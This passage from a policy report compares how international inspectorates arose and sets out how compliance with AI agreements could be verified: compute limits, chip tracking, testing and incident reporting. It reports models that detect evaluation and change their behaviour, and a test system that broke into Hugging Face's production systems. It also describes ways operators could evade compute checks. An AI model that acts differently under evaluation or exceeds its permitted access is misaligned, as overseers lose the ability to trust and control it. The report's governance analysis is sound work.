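| OPCW | About 5 | 13 | 4 |
| CTBTO | – | 38 | 30 so far |
| PCAOB | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| FATF | – | 0 | 11 |
| ICAO audits | 8 | 2 | 1 |

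Four of the six bodies had been seriously proposed more than ten years before they were founded. Only the PCAOB followed a sudden failure within a year, and it was the only one that a single legislature could create. FATF needed no treaty. Treaties take longer, especially with many parties. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) notes that 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months in 1947, while 125 countries needed 91 months in the round that began in 1986.

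The links between these events and what followed are less certain than the dates. The Long Island crash led to American ratings of foreign regulators, and only indirectly to ICAO's audits. openDemocracy's *The chemical-weapons ban* calls Iraq's attacks the "final spur" to the chemical treaty, but UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years of negotiations up to 1992, so the talks had started well before the late 1980s. According to the IAEA's *Decisive Years*, public pressure brought the United States and the Soviet Union to test-ban talks in the 1950s. That pressure grew after fallout from an American test sickened a Japanese fishing crew in 1954, but the treaty came 42 years later.

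Some smaller bodies and agreements came much sooner after a disaster. The German bank Herstatt failed in June 1974, and by the end of the year the central banks of the leading economies had set up the Basel Committee to coordinate bank supervision. Governments signed the first convention on ship safety in January 1914, 21 months after the Titanic sank, though the First World War kept it from taking full effect. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Operators worldwide founded a similar association, WANO, in 1989, three years after Chernobyl.

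None of these gave an international inspectorate power over governments. The Basel Committee writes standards but does not inspect banks, the ship convention left inspection to each ship's own government, and the nuclear operators review one another. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil gave a joint agency (ABACC) the right to inspect all their nuclear material in 1991, though no accident had prompted them. Fischer attributes the agreement to changes in both countries' domestic politics and in relations between them.

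### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to events that are sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of possible harm. They must also affect a definable place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of them at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition to argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event, because it spread gradually and experts had expected something like it.

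If focusing events (sudden, visible harms) drive reform, new bodies should appear soon after them, while people are still paying attention. The PCAOB, INPO and the ship convention fit this prediction. FATF does not, because drug money built up over years with no single such event.

Attention to an issue does not always lead to action. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda. But DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings in the United States often do this without changing policy. They also cite research suggesting that opportunities for reform tend to open after repeated events and seldom after one. *Policy Shock*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses ranging from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to reorganised institutions.

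Kingdon tries to explain the difference with a wider theory, in which a policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable plan and favourable politics coincide, and soon closes. Reforms should then resemble plans that were already drafted. The PCAOB fits well, since it closely resembled the regulator proposed in 1978. The 2020 law that lets the United States delist companies whose governments refuse audit inspections also fits. Senators had introduced it in 2019. The Senate passed it in May 2020, weeks after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese company listed in the United States, disclosed that staff had invented sales.

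Political change can also make it possible to found a verification body when no disaster has occurred, as in Argentina and Brazil. The end of the Cold War probably did the same for the test-ban treaty.

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses Baumgartner and Jones's idea of a "policy monopoly" to explain why policy stays the same for long periods. In a policy monopoly, stable arrangements control how people define an issue and who can influence decisions about it. American accountants had something close to this between 1978 and 2002, when Congress left them to review one another's work.

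The theory of policy windows fits most of the six bodies, but partly because it is flexible. After a reform, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a plan and some willing politicians. A stricter test would be to identify a window in advance and predict which plan politicians would adopt.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that societies find it hard to control a technology at any stage. Of the early stage, he wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Later, the harm the technology does is clear, but companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist changes to it.

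The theory predicts that a body founded early will partly misjudge its job, while one founded late will understand its job but have to make more concessions. The IAEA had both problems. Its founders expected it to store nuclear fuel and distribute it to members. By 1957, Fischer writes, there was a glut of nuclear material and competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined, so the agency would have had few customers. By 1970 the problem was clearer, but countries with nuclear industries to protect secured limits on routine inspection that later helped Iraq hide its weapons programme.

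Early control was also difficult, because governments can defend an industry they hope to have almost as stubbornly as one they already have. India fought safeguards in the 1950s, when its nuclear industry barely existed, because it wanted a large one. The Soviet Union sided with developing countries and called safeguards a "spider's web".

*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests Collingridge's dilemma against some 40 years of experience and finds him too pessimistic. Regulators often managed new technologies well when the harm came through a familiar mechanism, such as smoke from burning fuel. They still tended to act late, and started cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Nuclear power was Collingridge's strongest example, but its safety record turned out better than critics expected. The article puts the toll from Chernobyl at about 35 early deaths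 and 4,000 projected cancer deaths, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal power in 2010 alone.

This is partly because nuclear power has few sites, run by technically competent organisations, so operators could build in several layers of protection and learn from small failures. Those conditions also make inspection easier. The article finds control harder where scientists have only just identified how the harm arises, where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology is diffuse and loosely defined.

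### Agreements made before disaster

Governments have sometimes agreed to inspection before anything went wrong. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and lets its main parties send observers to any station at any time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, agreed before anyone had landed on the Moon, opens bases there to other parties' representatives, provided that access is mutual and they give notice.

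These rights posed little risk to the states, which had almost nothing to hide in either place. The Outer Space Treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where both superpowers already had military satellites, but it gives nobody a right to inspect satellites. The states accepted inspectors only where they had little to hide, as we would expect from the trade-off between transparency and security.

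In the same year, Latin American governments agreed the first treaty to require IAEA safeguards on all of a country's nuclear activities, according to Grumm's *IAEA safeguards*. No country in the region had its own nuclear weapons, although the Soviet Union had placed some in Cuba five years earlier, leading to the Cuban missile crisis. Argentina and Brazil, which had the most reason to want the option of building a bomb, did not accept full inspection until the 1990s.

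The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required governments to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals that they were already using. Scientists warned of the danger in 1974, but the chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made the threat visible before it had caused widespread harm. By that time the UN's environment programme had prepared the diplomatic framework, and the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. The protocol has cut the use of these chemicals by 98 per cent from 1990 levels, but it has no international inspectorate, and governments report their own figures.

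### Disasters that produced no inspectors

In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military cause only in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to check the Soviet account, so the cause stayed in dispute, and that dispute weakened the case for creating inspectors. Sverdlovsk hardly meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since the Soviet public learned the truth later than officials did.

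In autumn 2001, a few months after the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The American government's view of the protocol did not change, and in December it tried to end the negotiations altogether. Secrecy cannot explain this, because the danger was at the top of the news. Without willing politicians, the attacks and a detailed draft were not enough to produce an agreement.

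Governments adopted two binding treaties within five months of the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986. One requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the other covers emergency help. Neither lets international inspectors enter a reactor to check its safety. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same top severity rating, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

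COVID-19 led to a pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of talks. The agreement gives nobody direct power to enforce it, and the United States did not take part.

### Studies of past warning shots

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a much larger future risk believable. A review in The Option Space, a newsletter on international cooperation over AI, asks when such events have led to international agreements. It compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and identifies five helpful conditions:

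- an existing institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- governments whose interests point the same way
- a solution that is ready to use

Chernobyl met most of these conditions. Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days after the explosion, and the cause was soon beyond doubt, whereas governments still disagree about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, whose staff could draft treaties and whose experts both Cold War blocs trusted. The Option Space concludes that without the agency, governments would probably have needed years to agree on treaties.

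Three Mile Island released little radiation and harmed no other country, so it led to no treaty. But the US nuclear industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after Chernobyl. In 1982 the IAEA also began reviewing the safety of plants whose governments invited it. A small accident can therefore lead to methods that others adopt after a larger one.

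The five conditions are a plausible checklist, but the review cannot test them. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the review has only four main cases, chosen because they are well documented and because people who work on AI policy often cite them. The conditions also come from the same cases they are meant to explain, and the review presents its conclusions as "a rough map". A longer list, AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), includes events its compilers had not studied closely. Both studies cover policy or treaties in general, and most treaties do not create inspectors.

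### Does the body come first and the power later?

Governments may set up a weak body in quiet times and strengthen it after a failure. The histories of the seven bodies below give this idea some support.

| Body | Powers at the start | Main later gain | What came before the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspecting items supplied for peaceful use | All nuclear material, 1971; wider search for undeclared activity, 1997 | Non-Proliferation Treaty; Iraq's secret programme |
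| OPCW | Routine and challenge inspections | Naming those who used chemical weapons, 2018 | Attacks in Syria |
| CTBTO | Monitoring by sensors | None | – |
| PCAOB | Inspections, fines and bans | Threat of delisting, 2020 | Fraud at Luckin Coffee |
| FATF | Members' reviews of one another | Public naming, 2000; terrorist financing, 2001 | No single event; 11 September attacks |
| ICAO | Writing standards, from the 1940s | Mandatory audits, 1999 | Air crash and American ratings |
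| ABACC | Full inspection of two countries | None | – |

The IAEA and ICAO best fit the pattern of starting with limited powers and gaining stronger ones later. The PCAOB, the OPCW and ABACC had strong powers from the beginning, and the CTBTO does not yet have the right to send inspectors.

Even the IAEA grew mostly without a failure prompting it. Grumm, who once ran its safeguards department, recalls that in 1959 the safeguards division had five professionals, two secretaries and no budget of its own. The agency had 40 inspectors in 1970, 120 in 1980 and 190 in 1986, when they carried out 2,050 inspections. The main reason for this growth was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Japan and the Euratom countries ratified in the mid-1970s.

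Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 was a possible warning, but it changed little. Israel argued that safeguards could not be relied on to detect diversion there. The IAEA's Board condemned the attack and reaffirmed its confidence in the safeguards system. Governments widened the agency's powers only after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. That discovery was also a warning, since Iraq had not finished a bomb.

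American steamboats fit the pattern more closely and show the harm that can result. Congress required inspections in 1838, after a boiler explosion killed about 150 people, but local judges appointed the inspectors and the law set only vague standards. Congress wrote detailed standards in 1852, 33 days after another fatal wreck. In 1865 the overloaded Sultana, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a strong central inspection service in 1871, 33 years after the first law.

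Having a body in place seems to speed up the response to a failure. The IAEA had the Chernobyl treaties ready within months, and FATF produced its 2001 rules on terrorist financing even faster. In both cases governments wanted to act, and the measures did not require giving inspectors access to military secrets.

### What the arms-control data add

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms-control agreements since 1817 that researchers at Uppsala University have built. Specialists and students analysed the database over two days in April 2026, so their results are exploratory.

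In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 treaties by their oversight and found that nearly 40 per cent had none. They count 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The increase came as the Cold War ended, which suggests that better relations between rivals mattered more than any disaster. But their category of agreements with verification includes New START, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other, so the figures don't show how many verification bodies were founded.

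*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more dangerous weapons get stricter checks. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including how many checks a treaty provides, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions.

| Agreement | Score |
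|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.7 |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 53.7 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.8 |

The team concludes that political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. The scores depend on weights the team chose. The Antarctic Treaty ranks near the bottom even though it offers almost unlimited access, partly because having many separate checks raises a score.

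The database also provides evidence about the delay between signing a treaty and ratifying it. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the share of signatories that had not ratified it. If anything, that share was slightly smaller for treaties with more verification. Inspection may still deter some governments, since those that object to it may never sign. The researchers suspect that domestic politics matters most to ratification, as when the US Senate voted down the test-ban treaty.

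### The limits of a few cases

Six main bodies and a handful of smaller ones are too few for statistics, and the list includes only bodies that were founded. A table of founding dates therefore leaves out the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the biological weapons protocol of 2001, although each followed serious proposals and years of warnings. Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* is a better starting point because it covers agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect.

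Successful prevention can also be hard to see. Nobody can point to a disaster that an early inspectorate prevented, so the inspectorate may look unnecessary, while everybody sees its failures and the reforms that follow. The record will therefore make late action look more normal and early action less useful than they really are.

It is also easy to find a crisis before almost any date. Suppose that striking events in some field happen at random, once every three years on average. The chance that at least one falls in the t years before an arbitrary date is

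1 − e^(−t/3).

This gives 20 per cent for eight months, 81 per cent for five years and 97 per cent for eleven years. The eight-month gap between Enron's bankruptcy and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is therefore some evidence of a link, even without the debates in Congress. The gap of eleven years between Hiroshima and the IAEA's Statute is almost no evidence, so the case for that link has to rest on what the negotiators wrote and did. Chesterman traces the modern taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War, more than 70 years before governments agreed to create the OPCW.

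## What an AI verification body could check

Inspectors need a claim that evidence could prove false, such as that a company has trained no model with more than a stated amount of computing power. A promise to develop AI safely is too broad to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into such claims. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

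Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Site visits and interviews fit most naturally under oversight. Proof would include cryptographic records and re-running part of a computation to see whether it gives the declared result. Infrastructure would include chips, power meters and network equipment that produce evidence about how a data centre is working.

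| Evidence | What it can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Who bought AI chips, and where the chips should be | Smuggled chips, older unregistered chips, and who is using them |
| Power use | That a large computing site exists and is busy | Training an AI model can look like climate modelling |
| Site visits | How many chips are present and how cables connect them | Work done between visits, and sites nobody declared |
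| Logs | Which jobs ran, where and for how long | The operator keeps them and may falsify them |
| Re-running | That a declared job gives the declared result | Jobs the operator left out |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Few people may know, and they may stay loyal |

### No training run above a limit

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons treaty proposals focus on compute. Large training runs use enough power and equipment for outsiders to notice, governments can restrict the supply of advanced chips, and arithmetic operations can be counted. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but regulators rely on the developers' own figures.

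The number of operations in a training run is

C = N × s × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, s the top speed of each in operations per second, u the share of that speed it achieves in practice (its utilisation), and t the running time in seconds.

Take a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common unit for comparing AI chips, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs

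0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹

operations a day, so a run at the limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The same arithmetic gives the running times for other limits.

| Limit (operations) | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁷ | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

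Existing proposals span this whole range. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous AI development and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this plan with two others that would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, which a data centre could use to show that it had kept to the limit. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and verifiers check that the register is correct. The operator then has to show that any unverified chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

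A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. To rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations, verifiers would have to account for all but 2.9 million of those chip-days, or about 92 per cent. If a cheat could raise utilisation to 60 per cent, the run would need only 1.9 million chip-days, and verifiers would have to account for about 95 per cent.

Verifiers could check an operator's account of its computing work by re-running a random sample of it. Suppose the operator hides a forbidden run by falsely describing 8 per cent of its chip time. If verifiers re-run 28 equal stretches chosen at random, and can recognise every false one, their chance of missing the fraud is 0.92²⁸, or about 10 per cent. IAEA inspectors use similar arithmetic to decide how many cans of plutonium to measure.

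Re-running is harder than measuring a can. The verifiers need the operator's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets, so they would have to work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The operator might also design fake code and data to pass the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such fakes among the field's unsolved problems.

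### Split runs, hidden chips and better algorithms

An operator can also divide a run among several sites. Fifty sites with 2,000 chips each would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days if splitting the run did not slow them, or in 43 days if slow connections reduced their speed by a third. Each site would perform only 2 per cent of the permitted total. A limit must therefore apply to the whole run, and verifiers must know about every site that could take part. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards.

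Sites of that size are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. A program that recognises data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The threshold of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide even a site with 100,000 chips.

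Tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for the buildings that house them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors keeping a register of new chips would therefore have few places to watch.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each of these had the computing power of an H100, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three days. By comparison, the IAEA investigates a gap of 16 grams of plutonium between two countries' records.

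Better algorithms weaken a compute limit even if nobody cheats. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with 1.25 × 10²⁵, or 12,500 chips running for 29 days. After four years, 6,250 chips would be enough to do it in the same time, which is fewer than satellites can reliably detect. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would then have more sites and companies to check.

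Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, list other ways to get around a limit on training compute. A developer can train a model to just below the limit, then enlarge the model or improve it with a smaller training run. It can also transfer abilities from a larger model, or let the finished model do more computation each time someone uses it.

### Data centres and their declared uses

An operator might declare that a data centre runs finished models but never trains new ones. The centre's power use and network traffic offer some evidence of whether this is true, because training makes chips exchange much more data. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. However, the operators in that research had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who do. Ansari also found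 no published study of how often power readings would produce false alarms.

Inspectors could instead make training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones between sets. Each set could still be used to answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data transfer, but the sets could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check cables and switches without reading any code. They would have to keep watching the equipment, since the owner could rewire it after they left.

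*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another method, which is to check a whole cluster's traffic where it enters and leaves the data centre. This avoids having to trust each chip. A model trained and used entirely inside the data centre might send little traffic in or out, so a verification body would still need other methods as well.

Verifiers may also want to know where the chips are. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the method as not intrusive,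 but new and less well established than video inspection of a data centre, which needs intrusive preparation. The timing method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies a chip, because another device could then answer in its place.

Verifiers can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rented about a fifth of China's AI compute from data centres abroad in November 2026. One supplier, Megaspeed of Singapore, served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting advanced chips to China. A US rule issued in November 2026 requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A verification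 body would need similar customer records and would have to check for companies that rent under another name.

### Tests before release

To check that a model passed a test before release, inspectors must first know that the company tested the same model it released. They can compute a short code from the tested model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and compare it with the code of the version in use. Changing a single weight changes the code. A company could still give the released model new tools or instructions without altering its weights, so the agreement would have to specify when a change requires another test.

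The test must also protect both sides' secrets. The company wants to keep its weights secret, and the examiners want to keep their questions secret so that nobody can train a model to answer them. Some AI chips can run approved code in a sealed area that neither side can read. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand a well-resourced government trying to break in.

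Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this. Inspectors could therefore confirm every step of a test and still be wrong about how the model will behave with real users. They can usefully verify that a company carried out the agreed test, but scientists have to establish separately what a pass means. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for all technical rules, including limits on compute.

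### Incident reports

In summer 2026, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of hacking ability and used it to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in, but that OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own test.

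This delay would complicate any duty to report. If the deadline runs from the incident, a company can miss it without knowing that anything happened. If it runs from discovery, a company that monitors its systems poorly has less to report. Inspectors could compare the company's reports with its logs, victims' complaints and staff interviews. They would have much less evidence if an incident stayed inside the company, particularly if the company had kept no logs.

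Much of the world does not require AI companies to report on themselves. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed reporting laws. China's government has wide authority over its companies but spreads supervision among several agencies. In September 2026, the two countries discussed an emergency channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. It was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Lee and Hedlin argue that the channel will need information that companies in neither country now provide. Even where companies must report on themselves, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier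 AI* (2025) cautions that this does not replace outside oversight.

### Which IAEA tools carry over

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states, whereas most comparisons between AI and nuclear energy concern whole institutions. It groups the tools by whether their information comes from states' reports, the agency's own collection, or other material such as news and tips about third countries. It then looks for a counterpart to each tool in model development and in compute, and assesses how complex the counterpart would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start.

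Krawec discusses three tools in detail.

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reporting | Companies publish extra details about compute, tests and incidents | Medium | Companies must be willing |
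| Physical inventory list | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low | No body has the power to demand it |

Many of the 24 tools rely on measuring nuclear material, but those that carry over most easily to AI do not. For example, the IAEA's database gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day and tags them by country and plant. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. A similar database for AI could start soon, though it would miss anything a developer kept secret.

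The ratings are one researcher's judgement. An inventory ranks last, although it is the foundation of nuclear safeguards and counting servers is technically easy. The tools that are easiest to introduce leave the most control with the companies. Krawec therefore recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements, since the IAEA gains much of its confidence by comparing independent streams of information.

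### Capability cannot be weighed

The most serious objection to the nuclear comparison is that inspectors cannot measure a model's capabilities the way they weigh plutonium. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to explain how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

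Supporters of compute limits can reply that the IAEA counts a scarce material that every bomb needs, rather than measuring a state's ability to build one, and that advanced chips could play the same role. Like plutonium, a chip can be in only one place at a time, and few companies can make advanced chips. The comparison is weaker for setting a limit, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, while the significant quantity of plutonium stays at eight kilograms from one decade to the next.

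Finished models are even harder to check, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them and run them on far fewer chips than training required. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside known data centres and monitoring those centres closely. This would help only while no copy had leaked, and it would not help with models whose developers had already published the weights.

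A verification body could also check a company's work instead of its model's capabilities, as American inspectors do with auditors. Inspectors can establish whether the company ran its tests, investigated bad results and followed its own release rules. This is useful evidence that the company was careful, though a careful company can still produce a dangerous model.

### Years of research or inspectors now

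Many specialists think the methods that would protect secrets best are years away. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari cites an estimate that developing chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into use would take four more years. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to control.

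Dong is more optimistic in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing. Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, and that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of what a model did. Ansari agrees that the basic techniques exist but says proving a whole training run still needs research. That is a much larger task than recording one action, because the proof must cover months of work on thousands of chips.

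Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, say governments could begin "whole-lab inspection" now. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries. They could enter offices and data centres and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, but not change anything. They could also question employees and use AI systems to search the records for violations.

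These inspectors could check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips. For instance, they could see whether a company was using AI to design its next models without human direction, or which abilities it was training a model to improve. Companies already keep many of the necessary records for their own purposes. To find hidden projects, the inspectors would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute that companies declared, and then check satellite images and electricity use.

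The obvious drawback is that a rival government would learn nearly everything. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily, through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs. But a permanent right to read all of a company's secrets would reveal more than stealing some of them, and a government that believed its rival could steal everything might prefer to improve its security rather than grant access. They also suggest that if access broke down, each side could still slow the other by sabotaging its chip suppliers or training runs. Inspectors who had learned how a data centre worked would make that sabotage easier, which gives the inspected state another reason to refuse access.

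Choussat and Khoja point to the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads on each other's bases. The warheads were covered, so inspectors could count them without learning how they worked, while inspectors in an AI company would read the designs themselves. The example shows that rivals can admit each other to sensitive places, but with much less access than AI inspectors would have.

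The two sides disagree less about technology than they first appear to. Scher and Thiergart also say that inspections can often replace missing technical methods, and Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes closest to ready. The two sides disagree about whether governments would ever grant so much access. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that governments usually would not, unless they came to fear uncontrolled AI more than exposing their secrets.

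Human inspection also has technical limits. Brundage (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and considers the highest not yet feasible. According to Ansari's summary, that level is meant to detect active deception and combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring. Inspectors reading a company's logs would need some way to tell whether a government had helped falsify them, or had moved the forbidden work to another building, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha.

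Choussat and Khoja call their proposal low-cost but give no figure. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, though it probably missed some and companies have built more since. The IAEA visits about as many sites with fewer than 300 inspectors, so the number of sites need not be an obstacle. Recruiting experts may be harder, because AI companies compete for the same people. Lee and Hedlin report that the main US agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year and that its British counterpart has almost $90 million.

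Engineers have begun to test the less intrusive methods. Amodo is building a pilot that copies the data passing between chips on a single rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats parts of the computation to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, which makes its findings more persuasive than a developer's own demonstration. But tests on a few racks cannot show whether the methods would work across 100,000 chips whose owner was trying to cheat.

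## Proposed designs for an international AI body

Most of the international bodies now proposed for AI would begin with work that needs no new technology, such as reading laws or testing models. The proposals differ most on whether foreign inspectors should ever enter an AI company.

Proposals for a single "IAEA for AI" drew wide attention in 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), many experts had given up on the idea within a year because AI raised too many different problems for one organisation and relations between the great powers were too poor. They expected several overlapping institutions instead. The idea returned in 2026, when Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the AI Impact Summit that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that can respond quickly to change (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*).

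### Grading governments

Trager (2026), writing in Foreign Affairs on 3 December, proposes a body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which rates countries' controls on money laundering and lists the countries whose controls are weak. Governments would found the body through a summit or ministerial declaration, without a treaty. They would agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. The body would certify countries that met the standards and flag those that did not, and members would trade AI technology only with certified countries.

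The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, and might require companies to accept monitoring and outside safety tests. They might also let AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision and only if people could stop the process.

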